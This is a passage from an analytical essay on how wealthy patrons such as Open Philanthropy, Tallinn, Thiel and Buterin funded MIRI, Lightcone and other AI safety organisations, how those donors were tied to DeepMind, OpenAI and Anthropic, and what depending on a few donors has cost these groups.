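Rivals can also respond with their own information. If a company sends an expert to deny that the loophole exists, the chair has two confident accounts and may trust whichever visitor is more likeable. The contest is then nearly zero-sum again, unless the chair is good at judging evidence. So when officials reason well, groups whose claims are true have an advantage over groups whose claims are false. Drethelin's phrase about "less rational powerful people" is relevant because honest information is least useful to the people who are worst at recognising it.

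### Whether rationalists have an advantage

Commenters in 2013 mostly doubted that rationalists would be good at this. Yosarian2 thought that people who reason their way through a conversation will respond unexpectedly, and that this alone could count against them. Another commenter had put off building such relationships because it was hard, and was about to begin only because a powerful friend had recommended a strategy. They needed to call the project "Networking the Hard Way" to feel motivated. When asked about the plan later, the commenter shared it but had not done much yet.

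Skill at making friends is only part of what matters, though. According to the argument about information, an outsider's best asset is knowing something useful that officials don't. The rationalists had thought for years about questions on AI that few people in government had considered. This advantage is limited to AI and only helps with officials who want to know about it. The guests at MIRI's networking events in 2013 evidently weren't interested in the subject.

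The movement's background may also help it appeal to some wealthy donors. When effective altruists debated whether they could compete for rich donors, one argued that they had already made surprising progress in Silicon Valley, and thought that very large donors might spend more time than others deciding where to give and choose on less personal grounds. If so, a group that carefully compares charities has something they want. Tallinn is a donor of this kind. But success with a few donors from the technology industry doesn't show that the movement would do equally well with politicians, who have to please voters.

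A group with knowledge but little money might also do better to approach people below the top level. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, about a quarter of the offices that thought the visitors were ordinary constituents offered a meeting with a legislative assistant based in Washington or the local district director. Calling the visitors donors did not make a meeting at this level more likely. These staff work on policy and, unlike their bosses, will often meet a stranger who can offer only an explanation of the bill.

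## What wealthy donors did for AI safety organisations

MIRI did win over several very wealthy people, and it publishes what most of them gave. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists everyone who has given at least $5,000 and wants to appear there. These were the five largest totals on 30 April 2026:

| Donor | Total given to MIRI |
| --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | $5,411,216 |
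| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's giving | $3,372,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 |

The totals include matching funds that a donor's gifts attracted, so some donors gave less than the list suggests. In 2013 drethelin pointed to Tallinn and Thiel as the institute's powerful friends, and their gifts differ by less than $5,000. Tallinn still gives, while Thiel's foundation has given less than $500 in the past five years.

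MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor as its largest donor. In 2021 this person gave cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for about $15.6 million, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The donor let MIRI spend up to $2.5 million of this a year through 2024, and the rest from 2025.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that in early 2026 another anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave it $10 million. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna also supply most of Open Philanthropy's money, so their fortune has provided MIRI with about $26 million in all, more than any other.

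By comparison, about 350 people gave $1.8 million in MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. The total was just over half of the $6 million target, but the fundraiser was still the most successful in the institute's history. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, so Moskovitz's one gift would pay for one to two years of work at that rate.

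### How the donors came to the movement

Yudkowsky's essays on AI first interested Tallinn, whereas Thiel supported the institute before Overcoming Bias existed. Moskovitz and Tuna are harder to classify. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Coefficient Giving*, they were inspired by *The Life You Can Save*, Peter Singer's book on the duty to help the world's poor. Tuna left her job at the *Wall Street Journal* to work on philanthropy, and in 2011 the couple started the foundation Good Ventures. Its partnership with GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

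So a book reached them first, but it was about poverty. Moskovitz described his slower change of mind about AI in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025. When he began giving money to causes close to effective altruism, people there already cared a lot about AI, but he thought the danger was "sci-fi". He assumed that developers would keep a dangerous system off the internet and turn it off if anything went wrong.

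Moskovitz then watched companies connect their systems to the internet straight away, and saw somebody give an AI program the goal of destroying the world. He had also said that language models would never scale and couldn't do maths. He went back to his old statements, set out falsifiable assumptions, and found that events had disproved them. Rationalists recommend this habit, but he didn't say he had learned it from them.

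He still held those views around 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. By then Open Philanthropy had already given tens of millions of dollars to work on AI. He seems to have funded this work at first more because he trusted Holden Karnofsky and the staff than because of his own opinion of the risk. That is a point in favour of befriending powerful people, since a patron who trusts a group's judgement may pay for work before its arguments have persuaded him that the work is necessary. It also means that somebody had to persuade Karnofsky, who had doubted the institute's ideas in 2011.

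Moskovitz did not make agreement a condition of his gift to MIRI either. In the same interview, he distanced himself from effective altruists who want to pause AI development and mentioned Yudkowsky's "very confident statements". A few months later he gave $10 million to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. MIRI's announcement does not include his reasons.

Buterin had given MIRI more than $1 million before May 2021, when he sent it 1,050 units of Ethereum's currency, worth about $4.4 million. MIRI said the gift was a surprise, so its staff had probably not been pressing him for it. Some effective altruists had tried to interest him in their charities, and one of them was unsure afterwards whether they could claim any credit. The largest individual donor can't be counted as evidence for either spreading rationality or befriending powerful people, because outsiders don't know who the person is.

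### The links to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of these donors also helped the companies that went on to lead AI development. Landau-Taylor (2025), a critic of the movement, traced the connections in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He studies industry at the consultancy Bismarck Analysis and was already questioning the movement's leaders about their strategy in 2013.

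By his account, Thiel was the first investor in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought, and had met its founder at one of the Singularity Institute's events. If so, an organisation devoted to the dangers of AI introduced one of the most important AI companies to its first backer. Landau-Taylor doesn't show that Thiel and the founder wouldn't have met otherwise.

He also calls Tallinn a critical early investor, which seems too strong. Tallinn has said that he stayed out of DeepMind's first funding round, and that his investment fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Thiel does not seem to have invested for the sake of safety. He liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was an unfashionable bet. By late 2012 he found the company too expensive and too mainstream, and had stopped investing.

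OpenAI's origins involve persuasion more than money. Landau-Taylor says its founders explicitly drew inspiration from Yudkowsky's arguments about how powerful AI could become. He thinks the more immediate cause was a conference run by the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter there on the importance of AI safety. Months later, in 2015, they helped found OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

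The conference and the letter were advocacy by the definitions used earlier. If they led Musk to help found OpenAI, he resembles the rich man in the earlier example who decides to build powerful AI first, though Musk may have hoped to build it more carefully than his rivals.

In the next case, the money came from people in the movement. In 2016 or early 2017, OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed an unrestricted grant of $10 million a year for three years, along with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what the money paid for.

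Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week to encourage serious study of future policy problems and research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Open Philanthropy thought that AI might transform the world within 20 years and that, if it did, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the result than an organisation that worked only on reducing the risks. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded $3.75 million over three years to MIRI, an institute that warned about advanced AI, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. OpenAI, which was building advanced AI, had received eight times as much.

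Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties involved in the larger grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties make the board seat's value harder to judge. Karnofsky could already talk to some of OpenAI's researchers at home, so the $30 million mainly bought a vote on the board and regular meetings with the leadership.

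In 2021 the Amodeis left OpenAI to found a rival, Anthropic, citing ideas about alignment that came from the rationalists. Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest. Landau-Taylor reports that Anthropic soon received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder's arrest for fraud later shook effective altruism. Moskovitz is now an observer on Anthropic's board. He told Stratechery that he has long worried about whether funding research on AI systems also funds dangerous ones, and does not feel he has resolved the question.

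### A research field with patrons and without

Defenders of these donors can argue that this field of research would hardly have existed without their money. The claim is easiest to check for MIRI. Individual donors gave $1.8 million in its best fundraiser, about a third of the $5.6 million it expected to spend in 2024. If MIRI had depended on individual donors alone, it might have been about a third of its size.

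That estimate could be too high or too low. Some people might give more if they knew that no billionaire would make up the difference, while others gave because of the match. About $1.3 million of the $1.8 million arrived on or after Christmas Day, as donors tried to secure all the matching money. The patrons also saved MIRI time, since it held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025.

A patron can fund people to work on a problem for ten years but can't guarantee that they will solve it. MIRI scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while it rethought its strategy in 2021 and 2022.

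Open Philanthropy also supported people working on government policy. Landau-Taylor mentions $10.5 million given in 2023 to RAND, an American research organisation, for work on AI governance. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who had once studied threats to humanity's survival at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, could decide how to spend it. Landau-Taylor also mentions about $15 million in 2024 for small organisations that give activists a stable career in AI policy. He is hostile to the movement, so his opinion that it has "done very well at taking power" carries some weight. He agrees with the movement's admirers that it gained influence, but disagrees with them about what it did with that influence.

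Moskovitz said his philanthropy was "certainly" involved in the controls on chip exports, which supports Luke Muehlhauser's account of how they came about. He also said that most of its other efforts on AI policy had got nowhere. The second remark is easier to believe, because a funder has little reason to invent failures.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI put Karnofsky on the board, but Dario Amodei and Christiano were already researchers there when the grant was made. This weakens the claim that patrons put safety-minded people inside the companies. Open Philanthropy planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by. According to a second-hand account, one Open Philanthropy staff member thinks the board seat led to real improvements but cannot describe them because of a confidentiality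 agreement.

The seat passed to Helen Toner, who had worked for Karnofsky. In 2023 she took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Sutskever, who had also taken part, left the company months later. Dismissing the chief executive was the directors' strongest power, so the failed attempt suggests that their legal authority mattered less than the support Altman had elsewhere.

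### The charge that patrons sped up the race

Landau-Taylor thinks the movement caused the AI development it feared by telling software entrepreneurs that AI was the key to humanity's future, which led some of them to build it. He also says that effective altruist conferences invited the leaders of AI companies to speak and recruit from 2015. Leading figures in the movement did not publicly criticise those companies until 2022.

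He says that people inside the movement foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why they expected their campaign to help when it might inspire people to speed up AI. As he recalls these private conversations, both knew the argument, thought it entirely plausible that they would make things worse, and gave no reason to expect the benefits to outweigh the harm. Around the same time, MIRI judged that talking about AI risk at its networking events had achieved almost nothing, so its leaders may not have thought that many people were listening.

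Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) similarly argued that people who warn of extinction are among the AI industry's biggest champions. A LessWrong contributor sympathetic to the movement wrote in *Book Review*, an essay on David McRaney's *How Minds Change*, that most people who think like Yudkowsky regard the founding of OpenAI as a major "own goal", but also saw an advantage in having a leading AI company that openly said it cared about safety.

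The charge is strongest if the companies would have started much later, or grown much more slowly, without the movement. Thiel's cheque is the most likely to have made such a difference to DeepMind, because few investors wanted to back a company like it in 2010. By 2014 Google and Facebook were competing to buy it, and Musk had also tried. No one can know whether another early backer would have appeared a year or two after Thiel, or whether DeepMind would have run out of money first.

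People who defend Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI say that OpenAI would certainly have existed without the money, because it started in 2015 with other backers, who had talked of giving up to $1 billion. They think OpenAI would at worst have had to raise money from investors somewhat earlier than it did in 2019. Critics reply that research on new AI systems is unpredictable, and that more money meant more attempts at an impressive result that could attract the next investor.

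One critic compared the research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of winning. Thirty draws would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one win. But if OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, it had a 63% chance without the grant, and 30 more draws would raise this by only about 10 percentage points. If it could have called on the full $1 billion, the grant would have made almost no difference. The dispute therefore depends on how much of the promised money OpenAI could have obtained. One defender of the grant said, from experience of an AI company's board, that investors respond to a good story and smaller milestones, so OpenAI didn't need a single spectacular win.

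Anthropic's existence may also have pushed OpenAI to move faster. OpenAI reportedly hurried to release ChatGPT in late 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about safety, was about to launch something similar. Another competitor might soon have had the same effect.

Both readings can be true, because the same donors could have sped up both safety research and AI itself. Suppose, using invented dates, that without them safety research would have begun in 2018 and dangerously powerful AI would have arrived in 2040, leaving 22 years to prepare. If the donors got the research started in 2010 and brought the AI forward to 2035, they lengthened that time by three years. If they brought the AI forward to 2030 instead, they shortened it by two.

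Years near the end are probably worth more than years at the beginning, though, since more researchers are working by then and can study systems that already exist. If each of the eight early years was worth only half a later one, the donors in the first case gained the equivalent of four years and lost five. So even someone who thinks the patrons created the field has to estimate how much they sped up AI, and the evidence for that is mostly anecdotes about who met whom.

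Landau-Taylor's criticism is that the movement failed by its own standards. He himself sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, and he doubts that a delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse. If he is right, speeding up AI may have done little harm, and may even have done some good. People in the movement can answer his doubts about delay by saying that alignment research accumulates over time even if governments become less competent. But that would make any years they lost valuable, and so make his charge more serious for them.

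He does not estimate how much later the AI companies would have appeared without the movement's members and donors, so his evidence shows that they took part in the race but not how much difference they made. They probably gave DeepMind and OpenAI some help when these companies were small, but once the sums reached hundreds of millions, other investors would probably have stepped in.

### What became of the friendships

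Thiel has moved furthest from the institute he supported. A New Statesman review (2025) of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mentions both his early funding and his more recent statement that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist". He has argued that the Antichrist would promise peace and safety and bring about a stagnant world government, and that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. MIRI wants governments to restrict AI, so he now opposes almost everything it asks for.

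MIRI's aims have changed too. It began with the hope of building a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky was on the side of the machines as a young man, according to the magazine Arc. That hope may have attracted Thiel more than the fear that replaced it. If so, he is a poor example of a patron who turned against his friends, since they had changed their minds about superintelligence.

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and now has his own AI company, xAI. Buterin remained one of MIRI's largest donors. In 2021 he also gave the Future of Life Institute a large quantity of SHIB, a joke cryptocurrency whose price was soaring unexpectedly. *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws Support From Future of Life Institute* (2026), a news item republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, says that the institute and another charity, CryptoRelief, sold their tokens for about $500 million. A tenth of that sum would be more than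 MIRI's five largest named donors have given it in total. The article also reports that Buterin had withdrawn his support for the institute over its move into lobbying.

Tallinn and Moskovitz remained donors. Moskovitz stepped down as chief executive of Asana, his software company, in 2025, partly to spend more time on philanthropy and AI safety. He had previously left AI to Open Philanthropy's staff. He often disagreed with them but lacked the time to argue his side properly. He now took a more active part and began experimenting with AI coding tools himself.

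### The money from Anthropic

The next large donors may come from AI companies. All seven of Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In January 2026, Fortune cited a Forbes estimate that each was worth about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion in total. According to NDTV, Dario Amodei wrote that employees had also promised to donate shares worth billions of dollars and that the company was matching those donations.

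That estimate is out of date. It did not reflect talks that valued Anthropic at $350 billion, almost double its earlier valuation of $183 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the company's valuation had reached $965 billion and it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. If the founders' fortunes had grown in proportion, their pledges would be worth more than $100 billion. This is only a rough guide, because new shares have probably reduced their stakes and the price could fall.

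Some of the money is already available, because in February Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion in shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The article describes how large amounts of money might go to nonprofits with ties to effective altruism. A tiny fraction of it would be enough to transform AI safety organisations. At its recent rate of spending, MIRI could run for well over a century on $1 billion.

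These donors also differ from Thiel or Tallinn in how they came to know the movement. Woo notes in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism. Some will have read its arguments years before they had any money. If the movement's writing or conferences helped bring them to Anthropic, part of this wealth results from its outreach and from the recruiting that Landau-Taylor complains about. But a pledge to give money away does not determine who will receive it. Woo reports that charities are already talking to possible donors, and the causes that could receive a windfall include the welfare of wild animals and shrimp.

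## What dependence on patrons costs

Charities that accept money from Anthropic's staff will depend on a few donors, as MIRI has for about twenty years. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, has publicly documented in unusual detail how this can go wrong. In 2022 it had three large funders. By the end of 2024 it had lost two, and the third expected to halve its grants for years.

### When the money stops

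The first patron Lightcone lost was the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. It gave Lightcone about $4 million in 2022, mostly for a shared office, LessWrong and a related forum for AI safety researchers. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November that year. According to Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, his team had spent almost all of the money by then.

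A donor's bankruptcy can do more damage than a donor's change of mind. The people winding up a failed company can sue to recover gifts it made shortly before it collapsed, and a charity may have to repay them even if it has already spent the money on good work. After FTX collapsed, Lightcone offered its representatives about $700,000, a large part of Lightcone's assets, but they refused and sued. Habryka had left some of their messages unanswered because lawyers had advised him to wait, and he now thinks that was something of a mistake.

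The case ended in a settlement, which Habryka described in Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Lightcone returned about half of what FTX had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees. It therefore kept about 35% of the money, though it had already spent nearly all of it on projects that FTX wanted. FTX's fraud also reduced the support that Lightcone could expect from another patron, Jaan Tallinn. He helped provide $1.7 million for the settlement as an advance on his future donations, and he expects to give Lightcone only half of what his fund's advisers recommend until the withheld half adds up to $1.29 million.

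BERI, which supports research on threats to humanity's survival, returned all its FTX money. Habryka reported in *Habryka's quick takes* that EV US, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, had asked a court to let it repay all $22.5 million it received in 2022. He guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the bill. If he was right, the movement's largest remaining patron was paying for the failure of FTX, its second largest, and the charities came to depend even more on Open Philanthropy.

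One commenter on Habryka's account defended the principle of repayment because FTX's victims had got nothing for their money, while the charities had at least got some work done with it. The commenter thought large corporate gifts might deserve stronger legal protection if the company had passed a thorough audit. That would give charities a reason to ask for an audit before spending the money.

FTX also encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, though it gave nothing directly for Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue in Berkeley. Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million renovating it and took on interest payments of $1 million a year. After FTX collapsed, these commitments remained while Lightcone's yearly budget fell from $8 million to $3 million. Still, the venue has done better than Habryka predicted. In 2025 it cost about $3.6 million to run, including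 interest, and earned about $3.2 million.

The second loss came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In June 2024 their foundation, Good Ventures, said it would stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. It said its leaders had too little time and energy to engage with so many causes. It also said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

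The statement did not list the areas, so effective altruists pieced a list together in the discussion under Open Philanthropy's *An update from Good Ventures*. It included the welfare of wild animals, shrimp and insects, and research on whether AI systems could matter morally. According to Lightcone, Good Ventures would also refuse to fund any project that did almost any amount of "rationality community building". The cut affected less than a twentieth of the donor's giving, but it removed one of Lightcone's three main sources of money.

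An earlier warning came in Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023), which records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything except LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects.

Moskovitz had funded AI safety because he trusted his advisers, but when he joined the discussion in 2024, he said that he had deferred to them for a very long time, until it became too much. He had disagreed with the results of too many grants to keep trusting the rationalists by default, and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. He preferred to leave some good undone, writing "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore". Lightcone says that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still considered LessWrong well worth funding. So Lightcone lost the grants that its good standing with the advisers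 had won, even though most of them still supported it.

No donor owes a charity permanent support, and Moskovitz hoped that people who believed in this work more than he did would pay for it. One commenter thought that would be healthier for everyone. Good Ventures also partly reversed its withdrawal in October 2025, when it became open again to funding research on digital minds and a wider range of AI policy work on the political right, though its announcement did not mention the rationalists. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI a few months later suggests that his objection to rationalist community-building did not extend to every rationalist organisation.

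### Steering by choosing whom to fund

Sociologists use the word channelling for funders' tendency to steer a movement towards the activities they prefer. Much of the research on it concerns the American civil rights movement. In the 1980s J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied foundations' grants to the movement and found that the money mostly followed the protests and went largely to moderate organisations with professional staff. On this account, foundations affected which parts of the movement had secure jobs and offices, but did not start or divert it.

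The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued in 2019 that a left-wing foundation, the Garland Fund, used its money in the 1920s and 1930s to move the NAACP towards lawsuits over segregated schools. The NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, had previously put much of its effort into fighting lynching and mob violence. The legal historian John Fabian Witt disagrees. He thinks the NAACP's leaders, one of whom sat on the fund's board, used the fund to pay for a strategy they wanted themselves.

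An organisation that changes its plans to please a funder is hard to distinguish from one that finds a funder for its existing plans, because both will have the same accounts. A funder can influence an organisation's work without giving orders. If it pays for one kind of work and declines another, people who do the first kind keep their jobs and the rest find something else to do.

Habryka describes something like this at Open Philanthropy. Lightcone built the software that Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to distribute money, and then Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to attract more donors. Habryka says that Open Philanthropy's staff discouraged both projects over several years and declined to fund them. If so, the dominant funder made it harder for the field to find other funders, probably without meaning to. Another commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for a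 system that gave away his own money. Habryka's evidence is mostly his impressions from conversations, but Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear about it and accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time.

The 2024 decision led to a sharper disagreement. Habryka called it a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions that people might arrive at while pursuing the donor's own aims. For example, if a researcher trying to prevent an AI disaster decided that it matters what AI systems want and whether they can suffer, since people might one day need to bargain with them, Good Ventures would have refused to fund the work because of that conclusion. Moskovitz replied that he had first tried to be selective, but could not predict from his impression of a grant whether he would regret it. He could not know everyone in the community, so he used a broad rule.

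One commenter saw the same pattern in work on animals. The farm animal projects that Good Ventures still supported, such as campaigns to change how companies treat chickens, had existed before effective altruists arrived. Methods of stunning shrimp before slaughter had received funding only because the movement had once been willing to explore strange ideas. The established work kept its funding, which resembles what Jenkins and Eckert found.

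Lightcone kept LessWrong and Lighthaven and managed with less money rather than give up its community work to win Good Ventures back. The funder therefore had more effect on how much Lightcone could do than on what it wanted to do. An established organisation with loyal users can make that choice, but nobody can count the newcomers who picked a safer project and never applied.

### How seeking status can damage judgement

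Patrons can also affect what a group believes. The two rationalists in *Should rationality be a movement?* said that effective altruism had already compromised its commitment to truth. In their account, a movement that wants to have an impact wants to grow, so it protects its reputation and seeks status. It builds relationships with high-status people and gives them major speaking slots at its conferences, even if they are not rigorous thinkers. It keeps its distance from low-status people who have ideas worth hearing, and its members become more guarded in what they say. Its money and status also attract people who care more about those than about the mission, and who try to steer the group's conclusions in their own favour.

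The two gave no example of a bad speaker or a neglected idea. One commenter noted that the rationalists' own Singularity Summit had treated high-status speakers in much the same way. If both movements did this, the cause is probably not specific to effective altruism. Another commenter sided with the rationalists, arguing that attracting more recruits does not justify seeking popularity if popularity also ruins the culture they join.

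The 2024 discussion offers some evidence of guarded speech. One commenter felt that Open Philanthropy had once tried hard to be straightforward but now seemed to write its public statements to be easy to defend. Moskovitz said he had stopped explaining specific decisions because critics used every additional detail to attack him. His reticence is understandable, but other people use his decisions as evidence. A commenter knew several people who treated Open Philanthropy's budget split as a considered verdict on which causes matter most, and divided their own time and money accordingly.

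A student might choose to work on chickens rather than insects because Good Ventures funds one and not the other. But Moskovitz had said that he had thought about insects for a long time and might still be convinced, so the student would be mistaking one man's unsettled opinion for the result of an inquiry.

Moskovitz thought the movement's judgement had suffered in a different way. Rationalists practise "decoupling", judging an idea separately from its holder's other opinions. He thought this had become a purity test that welcomed people with fringe opinions as long as they were right about one unpopular thing, and that it was driving other funders away. Habryka replied that rationalists are very selective about whom they give lasting respect. He also argued that Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb had become donors partly because the community took strange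 questions seriously.

Moskovitz found that hard to believe, and neither man could settle the question. Tallinn's case supports Habryka, since the posts that first interested Tallinn were strange by the standards of the time. A group that drops its odder interests to please one patron may therefore fail to attract the next. But a movement can also conclude too easily that everyone who dislikes it is wrong. Moskovitz suggested that Habryka should at least treat the loss of a major funder as evidence about how attractive his ideas were.

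### Backlash

People outside the movement also react to its pursuit of influence. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, tries to gain influence within governments and companies, recruits students, and prefers to hire people who already worry about AI. He granted that achieving anything requires some of this. He thought AI safety did it more than most advocacy groups because its members focus on results and on elites, and feel that preventing disaster is urgent and that nobody else will act in time.

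His second claim was that society has strong defences against attempts to gain power. People know that arguments are often excuses, so they look at who would end up with more control and discount the stated reasons. Ngo's examples included attacks on billionaires' philanthropy, journalism that portrayed AI safety as a conspiracy, and a movement in favour of faster AI development and open-source models. He warned against worrying too much about bad publicity, since avoiding it can do more harm than the publicity itself. But he thought the damage accumulates and encourages an us-against-them attitude, which makes it harder to find out what is true.

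Moskovitz's experience in San Francisco fits this claim. He is widely disliked there because people think he supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz did not vote for Boudin, and Good Ventures' 2019 grant to a group that later backed Boudin was for unrelated work. A public correction helped only a little. Moskovitz has also said he worries about retribution for his national political work. Such hostility falls on the patron as well as the movement and gives the patron a reason to withdraw.

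Ngo expected the risks to grow as AI becomes more important, because more people will fight to control it, including some who are extremely good at winning such fights. He recommended work that gives a movement more legitimacy, such as informing the public or designing ways to stop any group from gaining too much power through AI. He also advised caring less about whether decision-makers currently worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, because competent people will respond as the danger becomes plainer. This advice is somewhat closer to spreading rationality, since it relies on officials' ability to reason and not on their agreement with the movement. He warned most strongly against believing that one must ensure a good outcome, because someone who believes this will try to control other people, provoke resistance, and then want even more control.

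Ngo disclosed that he worked at OpenAI when he wrote the essay and said the company had not reviewed it. But OpenAI is one of the companies that AI safety advocates want to restrain, and it would benefit if they sought less power. Ngo acknowledged that AI companies also seek power, but said he focused on AI safety partly because people already expect companies to do so. That explains his choice of subject, but companies will keep lobbying if their critics stop. His conflict of interest is a reason to check his evidence, most of which anyone can check. The weakest part is his comparison with other advocacy groups, for which he offered reasons but no measurements.

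A later reviewer on LessWrong scored the essay zero for a different reason. The reviewer argued that any subject that becomes prominent in American politics will split the parties unless the country changes its electoral system, and that AI safety advocates can do little about it. Advocates would have to choose between getting the attention that helps to pass laws and avoiding a partisan split. If the reviewer is right, advocates who behave less like power-seekers will prevent only part of the backlash.

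### To whom the movement answers

Legitimacy depends partly on who can object to what a group does and make it change course. Movement lawyers usually act for a community whose members can complain about them. For *Existential Advocacy* (2024), Bliss interviewed 53 people and observed the work inside one organisation of lawyers who try to protect future generations from catastrophe. One interviewee said that future generations "don't get to chime in".

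These advocates have developed formal procedures for choosing their goals and strategies, partly to reduce the effect of their own biases. That may well lead to better choices, but the advocates run the procedures themselves. Another interviewee considered the movement the most inclusive of all because it tries to preserve everything. Critics say that it draws attention away from present injustices. The movement's proposals also affect people alive today. If a law delayed a medical AI system by two years for more testing, the patients waiting for it could say whether the delay was worth it, and a group that claims to speak for everyone would have to answer them.

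In practice, a patron is the person who can most easily stop such a group. Moskovitz feels responsible for what his grantees do, but nobody chose him to represent future generations either. Lightcone would prefer to answer to its users, and asks people who benefit from its work to help pay for it. Readers who pay for LessWrong can stop paying if it gets worse. This makes the site accountable to people who like it, and they may not want the same things as the general public or the officials and companies it hopes to influence.

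### Ways to depend less on one donor

An organisation with many small donors would be less likely to lose all its funding at once. Lightcone has tried this approach since its large funders left, although its rescue in 2023 relied partly on Buterin and McCaleb, who gave $1 million each. In 2025 donations covered its net spending of about $3.1 million. In its 2026 appeal on GreaterWrong, Lightcone asked for about $2 million, and Habryka expected to close the organisation if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, about $57,000 above that minimum. Advertising could not fill the gap, since Habryka estimated that it would bring LessWrong about $40,000 a year against costs of over $1 million.

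Fundraising also takes time, and the 2026 appeal ran to almost 15,000 words. Small donors may be less independent of one another than they look. Lightcone says many of its readers got rich by buying cryptocurrency and Nvidia shares early, so a fall in those markets could reduce many of their donations at the same time.

Several large funders are safer than one, but less safe than one might expect. Suppose each of three funders independently has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, like the patron in the worked example. The chance that all three leave within two years is about 5%, compared with 36% for a single funder, but the chance that at least two leave is still about 30%. Lightcone lost two of its three in less than two years, and its funders' decisions were connected. Moskovitz said that when FTX arrived, he felt as if a variety of donors was emerging, and that he became fixated on the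 problem again once FTX had gone.

In a small community, friendships can prevent willing funders from giving. About half of the people who recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund have had to recuse themselves when Lightcone applies, because they are friends with its staff. One commenter said that a single cautious funder can refuse to support projects likely to embarrass everyone, and thought that FTX's rapid spending had paid for some that did.

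Donors can also let other people choose their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's system combines the views of many independent evaluators, and versions of it have distributed more than $100 million over five years. This can keep a donor's tastes out of individual grants. But Moskovitz delegated his decisions to Open Philanthropy's staff for years and still took them back. The Boudin affair convinced him that the public blames the donor for a grant no matter how many other people help decide on it.

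An endowment reduces dependence on a donor the most, because he gives a lump sum to an independent organisation and cannot take it back if he changes his mind. It is expensive, since an organisation that spends $2 million a year would need about $50 million to fund itself indefinitely by spending 4% of the endowment each year. The anonymous gift MIRI received in 2021, which it could spend only gradually, worked a little like a smaller endowment. An endowment would not protect a charity from a fraudulent donor's creditors, and it would worsen the problem of accountability, because the charity would answer mainly to its own board.

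Habryka repeatedly urged Open Philanthropy to fund endowments and now thinks it is too late. Moskovitz once suggested the idea himself, hoping he could then tell critics the decisions were out of his hands. His team told him this was naive. He said he might return to the idea in some years if it proves impossible to find enough other donors.

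## How earlier thinkers and movements answered the question

Philosophers have argued about whether to work for powerful people since ancient times. In the *Republic*, Plato proposed that philosophers should become kings or kings should become philosophers, and he tried unsuccessfully to produce a king of the second kind. A king who learned to reason well would combine the two routes, because he would already have the power to act on his conclusions.

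### Plato at Syracuse

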